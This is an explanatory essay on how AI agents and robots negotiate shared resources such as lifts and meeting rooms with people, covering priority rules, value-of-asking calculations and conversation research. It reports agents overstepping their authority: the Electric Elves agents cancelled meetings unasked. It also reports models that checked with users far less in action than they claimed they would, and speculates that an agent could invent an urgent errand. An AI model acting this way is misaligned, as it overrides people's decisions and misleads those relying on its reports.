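# How AI agents should negotiate shared resources by talking with people

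## What there is to negotiate, and with whom

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, in software or through a robot. Many of those actions require something that people need too. A delivery robot needs the lift, a household robot needs the kitchen scissors, and a scheduling program needs the meeting room at three o'clock. Each of these is a shared resource, meaning something that several parties want to use but can't all use at once. A claim is one party's wish to use the resource, along with any grounds for it, such as need, turn, ownership or role.

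When claims to a shared resource conflict, the agent can follow a fixed priority rule, set in advance, that decides who goes first without consulting anyone at the time. Or it can talk to the people concerned, for example by asking for the lift, offering to wait, or finding out who is in a hurry. This is negotiation in a modest sense, since most exchanges at a lift door last two sentences. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, use the term "goal conflict" for cases where the person's goal and the robot's exclude each other. In their opening example, a person is cooking when their service robot comes in and asks for room to clean the kitchen floor.

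Scholars studied this kind of talk for decades before robots took part in it. In conversation analysis, which the sociologist Harvey Sacks and his colleagues founded in the 1960s, researchers study recordings of everyday talk turn by turn to see how people get things done with it, including how they ask for help and turn each other down. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory explains the wording of a request by the threat the request poses to the other person's face, meaning the wish to be approved of and left unimpeded. In the much younger field of human-robot interaction, engineers and psychologists put people in front of robots, or videos of robots, and record what the people do and what they think of the robots.

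### The usual rules

The simplest fixed priority rule involves two robots and no people. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) tests two mobile robots that share a work area. Under the rule, Robot 1 has priority whenever the system predicts a conflict, and neither robot has priority otherwise. Robot 2 stops or drives to a waiting point until the way is clear. The paper describes this rule as simple and common, and uses it as the baseline for its own method. Because the rule depends only on whether a conflict is predicted, Robot 1 gets priority even if Robot 2 has a heavy load or Robot 1's path is blocked.

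There is more evidence about rules that involve people. The most familiar is first come, first served. Colombino, Gallo and colleagues, in *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, analysed about 16 hours of video from the lift lobby of one of their company's research labs. People applied the rule only weakly. They drifted towards the middle of the lobby without forming a proper queue, and moved to a door only when the lights marked it as the next to open. The lights were sometimes wrong, and anyone who then crossed to another lift could lose their place or have to renegotiate it. A robot that went by order of arrival would need to know who was first, which the people waiting in that lobby were often still working out.

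A second rule puts people before machines. The Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives a delivery robot on the pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them. *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators* (2025) describes a hotel in Okinawa where Mitsubishi Electric engineers used speakers beside the lift doors to ask waiting passengers to board before the robot, and then to ask everyone else to keep clear while it followed them in. The engineers chose this order because passengers move faster than the robot.

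Pedestrians can end up yielding to robots even where no written rule requires it. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept to its course, a pattern the paper calls "robot privilege". The robots honked or played a polite recorded voice almost exclusively at people in their way, and drove silently around dogs, signs and parcels. Florida's law doesn't apply in Seoul, but the contrast shows how much a robot's navigation software can determine who actually yields.

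Other rules are based on rank and role. In one of the simulated households that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built for *LUDIUS*, a test of robots' social judgement, elders come before children when the robot serves the family. Langara, a Canadian college, asks people in its notice *priority elevator use* to give priority in certain lifts to anyone with accessibility needs, "both visible and non-visible", to people who are elderly, pregnant or have limited mobility, to audio-visual equipment, and to freight and deliveries. An onlooker, human or robot, cannot apply the first item reliably, since some of the needs are not visible. Read literally, the last item reverses the rule of people before machines by giving a delivery robot priority over a student in none of the listed groups.

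Requests also differ in urgency. An interviewee told The Robot Report that when a lift goes into fire service mode or a medical team takes it over, the lift system can pass that on to robots so that they react accordingly. Lesser degrees of urgency are harder to classify. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* summarises experiments in which a robot claimed priority by stepping forward with an alert sound and a blue light. Participants found that this made the encounter faster but also more aggressive, and thought only urgent cases justified it. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which cases are urgent, since the label "delivery" may cover both a cooling pizza and a late box of insulin.

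The last common rule is advance booking, where a meeting room goes to whoever reserved it in the calendar. A booking records what someone expected to need when they made it, and people are much slower to cancel a booking than to make one.

Real places combine these rules. People in a lobby go roughly in order of arrival, but a wheelchair user takes priority, and a fire alarm overrides both rules. Fixed rules are still useful because they are quick, people can learn them and predict the outcome, and nobody has to answer questions while carrying shopping.

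### Claimant or allocator

An agent in such a conflict can be a claimant, seeking the resource for its own task or for its principal, the person it acts for. It can also be an allocator, controlling the resource that several people want.

*COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, uses the term "human occupancy conflict" for cases where a person's activity takes up the space or object the robot needs. A language model chooses how to resolve the conflict according to the user's preferences. This can work when the user is the person in the way, but when it is someone else, that person's preferences matter too.

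An agent's questions serve different purposes depending on whether it is claiming a resource or allocating it. A claimant's question is a request, which the other person can refuse, leaving the agent to wait or find another way. Because the agent speaks for one side, the person also has some reason to discount what it says about its own urgency. An allocator's question gathers evidence for a decision the agent will make in any case. The people who answer have a motive to exaggerate their need, and whoever loses can't simply refuse the outcome. An agent may also hold both positions, as when an office assistant that controls the room calendar has to decide between its own principal's request for a room and someone else's.

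How an agent should negotiate also depends on who the other person is. A bystander is someone whom the agent affects but who neither owns it nor chose to use it. At a Shanghai apartment block that bars food couriers, a robot introduced at residents' suggestion passes the gate, takes the lift and carries meals to the door, 上观新闻 reported in *社区不让外卖骑手进？* (2026). The person who ordered the meal is the robot's principal for that trip, and a neighbour waiting at the lift is a bystander, though they may swap roles the next day. Babel and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, expected such roles to affect how legitimate a robot's request seems. They expected a blunt command to be more likely to provoke resistance at home, where the robot is a servant and the person owns it, than in a railway station, where a cleaning robot represents the cleaning company and the passer-by is a guest.

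### Three cases

**The lift.** A resident with heavy shopping is waiting for the only lift in a high-rise when a delivery robot arrives with a hot meal. The lift is too small for both. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) used this scene in an online experiment, *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, in which letting the robot go first meant a 30-second wait for the participant. A rule that people go before machines would give the resident the lift, and so would first come, first served. A rule based on urgency might favour the robot, if somebody had ranked hot food above shopping. None of these rules depends on whether the resident has a call in two minutes or is free all evening and would happily wait, or on whether the customer upstairs is hungry or not home yet.

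In a scene from Kim and colleagues, resident A asks a household robot for scissors, but resident B picks up the only pair just before the robot gets there. Their scoring fails a robot that takes the scissors out of B's hand and also one that waits indefinitely. "First come, first served" favors A if a claim begins with asking and B if it begins with holding. Either way, the rule ignores how long B needs the scissors and how urgently A needs them, which would quickly settle the matter. B may want a single cut or may be sitting down to wrap presents all afternoon, and A may be standing over a half-opened parcel or may have asked in passing.

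In a hypothetical office with two large meeting rooms, a water leak closes one on Tuesday, and the software agent that runs the room calendar has two groups that need the other at three o'clock. Six engineers booked three weeks ago for their regular planning session, and a senior manager booked yesterday for a talk with a supplier. The agent could give the room to the engineers because they booked first, or to the manager because of rank. The calendar lists each meeting's title, organiser, headcount and time of booking. It doesn't show that the supplier has a two-hour train journey, or that three of the engineers are at home with colds and the others hope someone will cancel.

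In the first two cases the agent is a claimant, so it can give up its own turn. In the meeting room case it is an allocator, deciding which of two groups keeps the room. Both groups did everything right, so whichever one it moves loses something it had a fair claim to.

### Whether people comply and whether they accept it

Suppose the robot at the lift does ask. Compliance means that the resident does what the robot asks, which here is to let it go first. Acceptance is how far the resident approves of the robot's conduct, whether or not they comply. A resident may step aside and resent it, or may think the request reasonable but refuse because they are late.

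Researchers therefore measure compliance and acceptance separately. In 2021 experiments by Babel and colleagues, participants chose among four main answers to a robot's request, from getting out of its way immediately to not moving at all, and then rated the robot's behaviour on an acceptance questionnaire. Positive and neutral approaches did better on both measures, although the team had predicted that threats, commands and similar approaches would be less acceptable but clear the way more often. In the 2024 lift experiment, a polite appeal earned better ratings than a command, but Babel and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people would let the robot go first. Since the two measures agreed in one study and not in the other, researchers need to record both to find out whether they agree in a new case.

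Reactance is anger or resistance that comes from feeling one's freedom is threatened. It is different from refusal. A resident who says "sorry, I'm in a rush" and takes the lift has refused without reactance. Someone can also feel strong reactance while complying, such as a resident who gives way to the robot but is furious at its tone.

On the street, compliance is easier to see than approval, and it can mislead. The Seoul pedestrians routinely gave way to the robots. Many passers-by called the robots cute, and people who worked alongside them found them admirable, so some pedestrians may well have yielded with goodwill. But Cheon and Shin also spoke to a shop owner who had stood in front of a robot and been honked at, and stepping out of the way of a machine that keeps coming is weak evidence of approval. Occasionally the disapproval is obvious. Wilkins (2026) reported in *78-Year-Old Woman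 Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that police arrested a retired professor who had blocked a delivery robot in a peaceful protest against the fleet in her neighbourhood. Better wording is unlikely to have changed her mind, because she objected to the robots being there at all.

Neither measure shows whether the resource went to the party with the better claim. If the resident was about to miss a train but politely let the robot take the lift, the robot would gain compliance and perhaps a friendly rating, even though the resident should have had the lift.

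## When to ask and when to follow a rule

When a delivery robot asks a resident for the lift, it takes up a few seconds of the resident's attention to get information. Asking makes sense only if some answer could change what the robot does next. If the robot will wait for the next lift whatever the resident says, the question just delays everyone.

### The value of asking

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of a question before asking it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts their method for agents built on language models. The agent first estimates how well each available action would turn out, given its uncertainty, and picks the best. Then, for each answer it might hear, it revises its estimates and picks the best action again. It averages the expected results of these choices, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value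 of asking is that average minus the expected result of the best action without asking. The agent should ask only if this value outweighs the interruption and delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot at the lift puts the probability that the resident is in a hurry at 0.4. Going first carries a penalty of 10 if the resident is in a hurry and 1 if they aren't. Waiting carries a penalty of 4 either way, because the meal cools and the customer gets impatient.

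| What the robot does | Cost if the resident is in a hurry (probability 0.4) | Cost if not (probability 0.6) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Waits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks, gets a truthful answer, then takes the cheaper option | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |

If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is to wait, which carries a penalty of 4. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it waits only for residents who are in a hurry, and the expected penalty falls to 2.2. Asking therefore reduces the expected penalty by 1.8, and the robot should ask if the question itself adds less than that.

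In a building where residents are rarely in a hurry, the question is worth much less. If the probability that a resident is in a hurry is 0.05, going first without asking has an expected loss of 1.45, and a truthful answer reduces that to 1.15, a gain of only 0.3. The question is worth most, 2 units, when the probability is one third, because going first and waiting then have the same expected loss.

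An agent should sometimes ask even when it is confident. Suppose only one resident in fifty has an urgent need, such as getting to a sick child upstairs, but going ahead of that person causes a loss of 200. The robot can be 98% confident that nobody will mind, and asking is still worth 2.94, more than in the original example. Many agents ask whenever their confidence drops below a set level. Dong and colleagues criticise this method because it ignores how much harm a mistake would do.

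The figures also depend on people telling the truth. If half of the unhurried residents say they are in a hurry (a later section covers people's reasons to overstate their need), the robot waits for many people who don't need it to, and the value of asking falls from 1.8 to 0.9. In the building where only 5% are in a hurry, the value falls to zero. Most people there who say they're in a hurry aren't, so the robot would do better to go first whatever they say, and asking only to ignore the answer is surely worse than not asking.

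The table also involves a moral choice, because it adds the resident's lost time to the customer's cold meal as if the two mattered equally. A robot that counted only its customer's interests would enter zero for the resident's delay, so it would always go first and never have a reason to ask. Whoever builds or runs the robot has to decide how much a bystander's time should count, because the method can't settle that.

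### Thresholds and time-outs

Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.5. In the original lift example, the robot should then go first without asking if the probability that the person is in a hurry is below about 0.08, wait without asking if it is above about 0.83, and ask if it is in between.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived two probability thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email the user had open and offered to put appointments in the calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who wanted it or for someone who didn't. Asking first is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the calendar, because it adds a step, but better than acting when the user doesn't. So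 LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two and acted above the higher one.

The program's thresholds changed with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program needed to be surer before it acted. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a rush, so the program lowered its threshold for acting. Users could also set both thresholds themselves, which suited people who knew how much interruption they would tolerate but didn't want to assign numbers to outcomes. If the user ignored a question, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

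A mobile robot can sometimes avoid asking by announcing what it is about to do. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) describes a planner for a robot whose path crosses a person's. At every step, the planner chose how the robot would move and whether it would send a signal through a device the person wore. In a user study, people found the robot easier to understand, made less effort and trusted it more than when it only avoided collisions. A signal is less of a burden than a question because the person doesn't have to reply, but the robot doesn't learn how urgent the person's errand is.

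LookOut could safely give up on an unanswered question because nobody else was waiting for the answer, but with a shared calendar somebody usually is. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that about ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used in the second half of 2000. Each had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Its hardest job was to decide whether its user would make a meeting on time. The user generally knew better than Friday, but might not reply, and meanwhile colleagues were waiting in the meeting room.

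The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices what to do and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely, and so did the user's colleagues. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. One user's Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user hadn't answered in time. Another, which had generalised too far from a few examples, cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third correctly applied a rule it had learned, but delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, which took up everybody else's afternoon. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

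The replacement was what the team called a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday planned a whole sequence in advance: whom to ask, how long to wait for them, when to take the decision back, and whether to buy time by postponing the meeting. To compare sequences, it weighed four things:

- how good a decision each party was likely to make
- how likely an answer was by any given time
- what the delay cost everyone else
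- what a postponement would cost and how much time it would gain

Scerri and colleagues calculated scores for four strategies for a small meeting in which the user, then in the office, had an active part. Acting alone scored 14.8, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. Asking for a limited time and then acting scored 41.9, and adding a postponement in between raised that only to 42.05. Nearly all the benefit came from asking with a plan for what to do if nobody answered. For a large meeting where the user would mostly listen and was away from the department, asking first scored no higher than acting alone, presumably because the user was unlikely to answer in time.

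Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and didn't repeat any of the earlier disasters. That is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and nobody ran the old version alongside for comparison. The new version also led some people to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting. Users felt they had less privacy, too, because their agents tracked them and posted their whereabouts on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later listed privacy and the social norms of offices among the project's main lessons.

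The team also varied the penalties in Friday's planner to see how often it would choose to ask. As the penalty for rescheduling increased, the number of situations in which Friday asked rose and then fell. When the penalty was small, a mistake hardly mattered, so Friday could act alone. When it was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule, so it didn't need to ask. Asking was most useful when the penalty was moderate, for the same reason that the lift question is most useful when going first and waiting look equally good.

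### What fixed rules do better

Electric Elves also supplies some evidence that when cases are much alike, planning each one afresh gains little over following a fixed rule. The group chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, and a full planner decided when to close the bidding. Scerri and colleagues noticed that the meetings and the pattern of bids barely changed between auctions, so they tried replacing the planner with three lines of code that followed the same simple strategy every time. On records of three real auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other, in auctions that could run for days.

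A fixed priority rule has other advantages over asking. It is quick, which matters when a lift door closes after a few seconds. It is predictable, so a resident who knows that robots always wait can walk straight in without stopping for a question. It treats everyone alike, whereas asking favours people who are confident, fluent in the robot's language and able to hear it. It also prevents bargaining, because if people always go before robots, neither a resident nor the robot's owner gains anything by exaggerating how urgent a trip or delivery is.

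Rules are also easier for current AI systems to get right. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios left it unclear how much the user had authorised, and the models matched the majority view of three human annotators only 51% to 73% of the time. Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy determined the right answer, and they scored 97% to 100%. The annotators often disagreed with one another on the unclear cases, so part of the gap comes from questions with no settled answer. Even so, people can predict what an agent will do at a lift door much more confidently if it has a rule.

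The case against rules is that a rule works only while the assumptions behind it are true. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, one household holds a party, having invited all the affected neighbours and got their consent. A police officer who enforces the ban protects nobody, because everyone it was meant to protect has agreed to the noise. A rule can also be consistently unfair. If its writers overlooked some group's needs, it will keep failing to meet them, even when it is applied to everyone alike.

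The lift figures help to show that a rule is better than asking in emergencies and in frequent, trivial conflicts. If the robot is carrying a defibrillator and waiting costs 100, it should go first whether or not the resident is in a hurry, so no answer could change its decision and asking is worth nothing. If two parties reach a wide doorway a moment apart and all the original costs are a tenth as large, asking is worth 0.18, well below the 0.5 it costs. A robot that meets a hundred people a day in a corridor would waste a lot of their time by consulting each of them.

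Asking is better than following a rule when someone may have an unusual need that the rule can't detect, as with the one resident in fifty, or when the stakes are high and there is time to talk. If the agent that runs the room calendar learns of the leak on Tuesday morning, it has hours to settle who gets the remaining room at three o'clock. It can easily message each group, and would learn that half the engineers are ill and that the supplier has a long train journey.

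Most agents should probably follow a rule by default and ask when there may be reason for an exception. The lift robot could normally wait, and ask to go first only when the resident doesn't seem to be in a hurry, for example when they are sitting on the lobby bench with a newspaper. The calendar agent could keep the earlier booking unless someone gives a reason to reconsider it. The weakness of this design is that people learn how to get exceptions. As exceptions become easier to claim, people increasingly treat the default as a starting point for bargaining, which the rule was meant to prevent.

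Electric Elves used rules to limit a flexible planner. Users could forbid their agent, Friday, to move meetings to the lunch hour, or require it to ask in certain circumstances, and the planner then found the best strategy within those limits. This was sensible because users knew their own habits better than the designers did but couldn't have expressed them as probabilities.

### Reasons instead of priority numbers

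Robots that meet at a doorway have to settle who goes first, just as people do, and engineers have generally solved this with rules. Some have robots keep to the right, some let the first arrival through, and some give each robot a priority number or a budget to bid for the right of way. Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra (2025), in *GAMECHAT*, object that such numbers are often arbitrary and that an auction needs a central authority to run it fairly. In their system, the robots tell each other what they are doing and agree on whose errand matters more.

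GameChat is another design that combines conversation with a rule. It was tested in simulation with two robots that had to pass through the same narrow gap. Each had a small language model and an errand, such as taking someone to the emergency room, taking someone to the airport or buying groceries. The instructions didn't rank the errands. When the robots came within sight of each other, they kept moving and exchanged up to four messages each. If they agreed, the robot with the more urgent errand kept its speed, and the other slowed just enough to reach the gap as the first one left it. Until they agreed, or if they never did, they followed a fallback rule that let the robot that would reach the gap sooner go first.

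The tests covered 18 versions of a doorway and 18 of a crossing. Without conversation, the robot with the more urgent errand went first half the time, as it would by chance. With conversation it went first every time, even when it started farther away. The exchange took about 2.8 seconds on average.

The practical gain was smaller than those percentages suggest. When the robots had to talk while already on course to collide, the urgent robot reached its goal about a quarter of a second sooner in the doorway and half a second sooner at the crossing, while the other robot finished about 0.3 seconds later. The order mattered little because the robot that went second only had to slow down briefly. At a lift, it would have to wait for a whole trip, so getting the order right would matter more.

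Mahadevan and colleagues kept to errands with an obvious order of priority, since reasonable people could disagree about closer cases. They also had to revise the prompts carefully before the models stopped forgetting their errands or what they had agreed to. The models were honest, but the researchers acknowledge that a less cooperative agent could invent a trip to the hospital. Since every speaker was a machine, the experiment can't show how a person carrying groceries would respond to a robot that says its errand is more important. It does show that agents can compare reasons in a few seconds without anyone having scored those reasons beforehand.

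### When language-model agents ask

Language models are better at phrasing a question than at knowing when to ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which ten models consistently asked for too little clarification, increasingly so as a conversation went on, and in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Coding agents can ask too few questions or too many. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that a model left to decide whether to ask often misses necessary questions, whereas a method that writes several versions of a program and asks wherever they behave differently produces many unnecessary ones. Agents may do better in actual use. A study by Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development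 but barely exist anywhere else*.

What a model says it would do doesn't reliably predict whether it will check with the user. Pochampally first had ten models judge whether to go ahead with a proposed action or check with the user, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten checked less often when carrying out the tasks, and one dropped from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. A developer who tests an office agent by describing the room conflict and asking what it would do may therefore get a reassuring answer and later find that it has moved the engineers without asking anyone.

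The same study changed one feature of a scenario at a time. All ten models became more cautious when an action was hard to undo, and much more cautious when nobody had requested it. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Seeing a result is different from being affected by it, but the finding is slightly worrying for shared resources, where the person who most needs a say is often someone other than the user.

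Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-asking calculation by having a language model estimate each part of it: what the user might want, how they might answer, and how good the resulting decision would be. In one test, the agent played a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing the right disease was worth 10. With a small penalty per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best version of an agent that asked until it was confident enough. Across four kinds of task and several penalty sizes, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

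*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) was less favorable to the value-of-information method, finding that a fixed limit on questions spared people's attention more than a case-by-case estimate did. The study scored how much attention each agent's questions demanded of simulated customers, with higher scores for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Agents free to ask as they liked earned 49.4 points for their work, with an attention score of 29.5. Agents using a version of the value-of-information method earned 47.4 points and did not reduce the demand on customers, with an attention score of 30.7. A limit of one to three questions per task lowered that score to 13.7, while the agents still earned 44.7 points. The method's poor result may partly reflect the version tested, which compared a threshold with how much an answer would tell the agent about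 the user's needs. That is not quite the same as how much the answer would improve the decision.

Some models were much better than others at choosing what to ask. Among the eight that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions as any of the rest, for the same demand on the user's attention. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained.

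An agent that needs to ask should usually ask early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with incomplete instructions, supplying the missing information at different points in the task. When the goal was missing, agents on one set of tasks succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 39% if they learned it after 70%, which was no better than never learning it. Learning which data to use helped until about halfway through, but learning it near the end left agents worse off than never learning it. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three, but late answers lose value whatever the model, because an agent that has already acted on a wrong guess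 has to undo the work, and sometimes can't. A calendar agent should therefore ask the engineers before it tells the supplier that the room is free.

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent asks its own user, who wants the task to succeed and has every reason to answer truthfully. A resident at a lift door may have a goal that conflicts with the robot's. The results are therefore good evidence of whether agents notice that they are missing information, but much weaker evidence of whether they would recognise that a bystander deserves a say.

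### Agreement without a conversation

When no rule fits and asking would interrupt someone, an agent can instead try to work out what the people concerned would agree to if they talked. Psychologists call this virtual bargaining. People often do it, as when someone moves a neighbour's parcel out of the rain without asking because the neighbour would obviously say yes.

Levine and colleagues include virtual bargaining in a broader proposal called resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that people with different values can work out what to do by considering what they would agree to under fair conditions. "Resource-rational" means that the agent puts only as much effort into a problem as it deserves. The agent's methods range from actual bargaining among the people affected, through several ways of simulating a bargain, to following rules, which Levine and colleagues treat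 as stored results of earlier bargains.

Levine and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes by multiplying together what each person gains relative to no cooperation. An arrangement in which two people gain 4 each scores 16. One in which they gain 9 and 1 scores only 9, although the total gain is larger, so the method favours outcomes that are reasonably good for everyone. The agent then subtracts the effort needed to find the arrangement. It should move from a rule to a simulated bargain, or from a simulation to a real conversation, only if the better outcome is worth the extra effort. This extends the value-of-asking calculation to the agent's own thinking.

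Levine and colleagues gave language models 120 easy cases, where following a common rule and simulating a bargain lead to the same answer, and 120 hard ones, where everyone benefits if the agent breaks the rule. In one type of case, a research collaborator who owned a protected file on a shared drive could not be reached. Models told to apply rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right on both and wrote the most. Models told to first consider how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, and then choose a method, fell between the other two in both accuracy and how much they wrote.

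The meaning of "right" is less clear here. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they used the outcome that a simulated bargain should produce. The results show that models can reason this way when told to, but nobody asked the owners of any files whether they would have agreed.

The main objection to virtual bargaining is that a guess about what people would accept isn't their acceptance. Part of the problem is that the agent lacks information. Levine and colleagues allow it to fill in what it doesn't know about someone with reasonable assumptions, but these often can't supply the fact that would settle the conflict. A lift robot that simulates a negotiation with a resident still doesn't know whether the resident has a call in two minutes. It still puts the probability at 0.4, loses the same 4 by waiting, and misses the 1.8 that a real answer would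 have been worth.

The other part of the objection would remain even if the agent guessed perfectly. Pochampally treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the agent knows every relevant fact. Someone whose colleague borrows their laptop without asking may be annoyed even if they would gladly have lent it, because the decision was theirs to make. An agent that works for one side and answers for both can also easily convince itself that the other side would agree.

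Defenders of the approach fairly reply that asking isn't always possible and that a rigid rule may be worse for everyone. Levine and colleagues keep actual bargaining among the available methods and consider it especially important in new situations where several parties need a definite agreement. Simulation is most convincing when the people concerned are out of reach, the benefit to them is plain and the action is easy to reverse. It also works for small things that hardly need discussion. If resident B is halfway through a single cut, the household robot can assume that B will hand over the scissors in a moment, and wait. The resident at the lift is standing a metre away, so the robot has little reason to guess the answer instead of asking. If three o'clock is five minutes away and none of the engineers has replied, the calendar agent may have to guess what they would accept, but it should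 tell them what it assumed and give them a chance to object.

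## How people ask, offer and refuse

An agent that asks for the lift or the scissors has to ask in a way that people will recognise and answer. Recordings of people making small, everyday requests show habits that few people could describe from memory. For instance, people often get help without asking for it, and they don't usually say "no" when they turn a request down.

### Getting help without asking

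*Recruitment* (Kendrick and Drew, 2016) covers about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues speaking British or American English. In each case, someone had or was about to have a practical difficulty while other people were around. Kendrick and Drew use "recruitment" for any way one person comes to help another, asked or unasked. They found five methods of recruitment, from very explicit to barely noticeable.

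The most explicit way to get help is to request it. Graham has rolled a cigarette and can't light it, so he asks whether anybody has a lighter, then points to some matches on the grass and asks Daniel to pass them. Other people only report a difficulty. Kerry, who is cooking with her housemates, complains that she will have to eat in front of the researchers' camera, and James offers to turn it off for a while. An alert is even less explicit, because it doesn't say what the problem is. Travis is trying to sign a form on his knee and says "oh god", and Kevin has to look over and work out what is wrong before he holds out a stack of papers to lean on.

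Sometimes nobody mentions the problem. Mark tilts his head to see a picture that is upside down to him, and Rachael lifts the book so he can see it. Kendrick and Drew call Mark's movement an embodied display. In the least explicit cases, the helper anticipates the difficulty. When Becky gets up to answer her phone in another room, Shannon starts sliding her chair out of the way before Becky reaches it.

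Only the request obliges the other person to respond. Graham has already chosen the solution, so Daniel can either carry it out or refuse. Kerry hadn't asked James for anything, so he could have gone on preparing dinner without turning her down. A report lets the listener volunteer help and decide what kind to give.

In *Recruitment in English*, Kendrick counted responses in 211 sequences, mostly requests, from nearly 12 hours of video. Listeners gave a spoken answer to 69% of the requests phrased as questions, but to only 52% of those phrased as statements, such as "I need to check the microphone". Otherwise they acted without speaking or did nothing. This fits the idea that a statement leaves people freer, although the sample included only 33 statements.

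A delivery robot that says "the customer on the ninth floor is waiting for this meal" therefore puts less pressure on the resident than one that says "can I take this lift?" The first robot is also more likely to get no reply. If it makes the same announcement at every lift door, residents will presumably soon hear it as a request anyway.

People often try to solve a problem themselves before involving anyone else. At a barbecue, Alison stops, frowns, puts a hand to her chin and looks along the table for about two seconds until she spots the lighter she wants. Someone could have seen her searching and helped, but nobody was looking. In another recording, Liz rubs her lip while talking to Charlotte, who turns away without reacting. Liz then asks to borrow "a bit more" of Charlotte's moisturiser, and Charlotte starts turning to her bag before Liz has finished the sentence. Rubbing her lip didn't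 get Liz an offer, but it may have made her request easier to understand.

A robot can make a need visible in much the same way, by stopping where people can see both it and its load. This works only if someone is watching, and people in a lift lobby are often looking at their phones. A software agent has no body to watch, but it can report a problem. After the water leak, the calendar agent could just tell both groups about the clash, and the engineers might offer to move before the agent asks anyone to.

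### The dispute over offers and requests

Sacks claimed in his lectures that there is "a preference for offers over requests". This may seem to imply that having to ask is second best, and that a considerate agent should wait for offers. In conversation analysis, a preference is a pattern in which people do one thing readily and tend to delay, soften or avoid the alternative, not a private wish.

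Emanuel Schegloff, another founder of the field, made the fullest case for this preference. He argued that people tend to make requests late in a conversation and to add explanations and excuses. They also hold a request back until they can present it as a return for something, or disguise it as another action, even an offer. Gene Lerner had already argued in 1996 that listeners who can tell a request is coming often make an offer first, which saves the speaker from asking.

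In *The putative preference for offers over requests*, Kendrick and Drew (2014) checked Schegloff's claim about timing against 58 offers and 39 requests in British and American phone calls, and found the reverse. Requests were most common near the start of a call, with a smaller cluster near the end, while offers mostly came late.

This is partly because people often phone someone when they want something, and soon get to the point. The count is therefore good evidence against a general rule that requests come late, but weaker evidence about two strangers who meet at a lift, since neither came to ask for anything.

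The rest of the evidence doesn't separate offers from requests very well either. People explain their offers too. Gladys tells Emma that Bill is off playing golf and that she has to wash her hair, and only then says she thought Emma might like the newspaper. She calls this a "proposition", so offers can also go by other names. Kendrick and Drew also looked at Lerner's examples and noticed that the speakers finished their requests even though the other person had already begun to offer, when they could have stopped if the offer had come as a relief.

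An offer can also be awkward to receive. It may leave the recipient owing a favour, even for something as small as a newspaper, and it may imply that they need help. Kendrick and Drew consider these effects as much of a threat to face as the imposition of a request. If a robot offers to wait for the next lift, a resident could feel that they owe the delivery company a favour.

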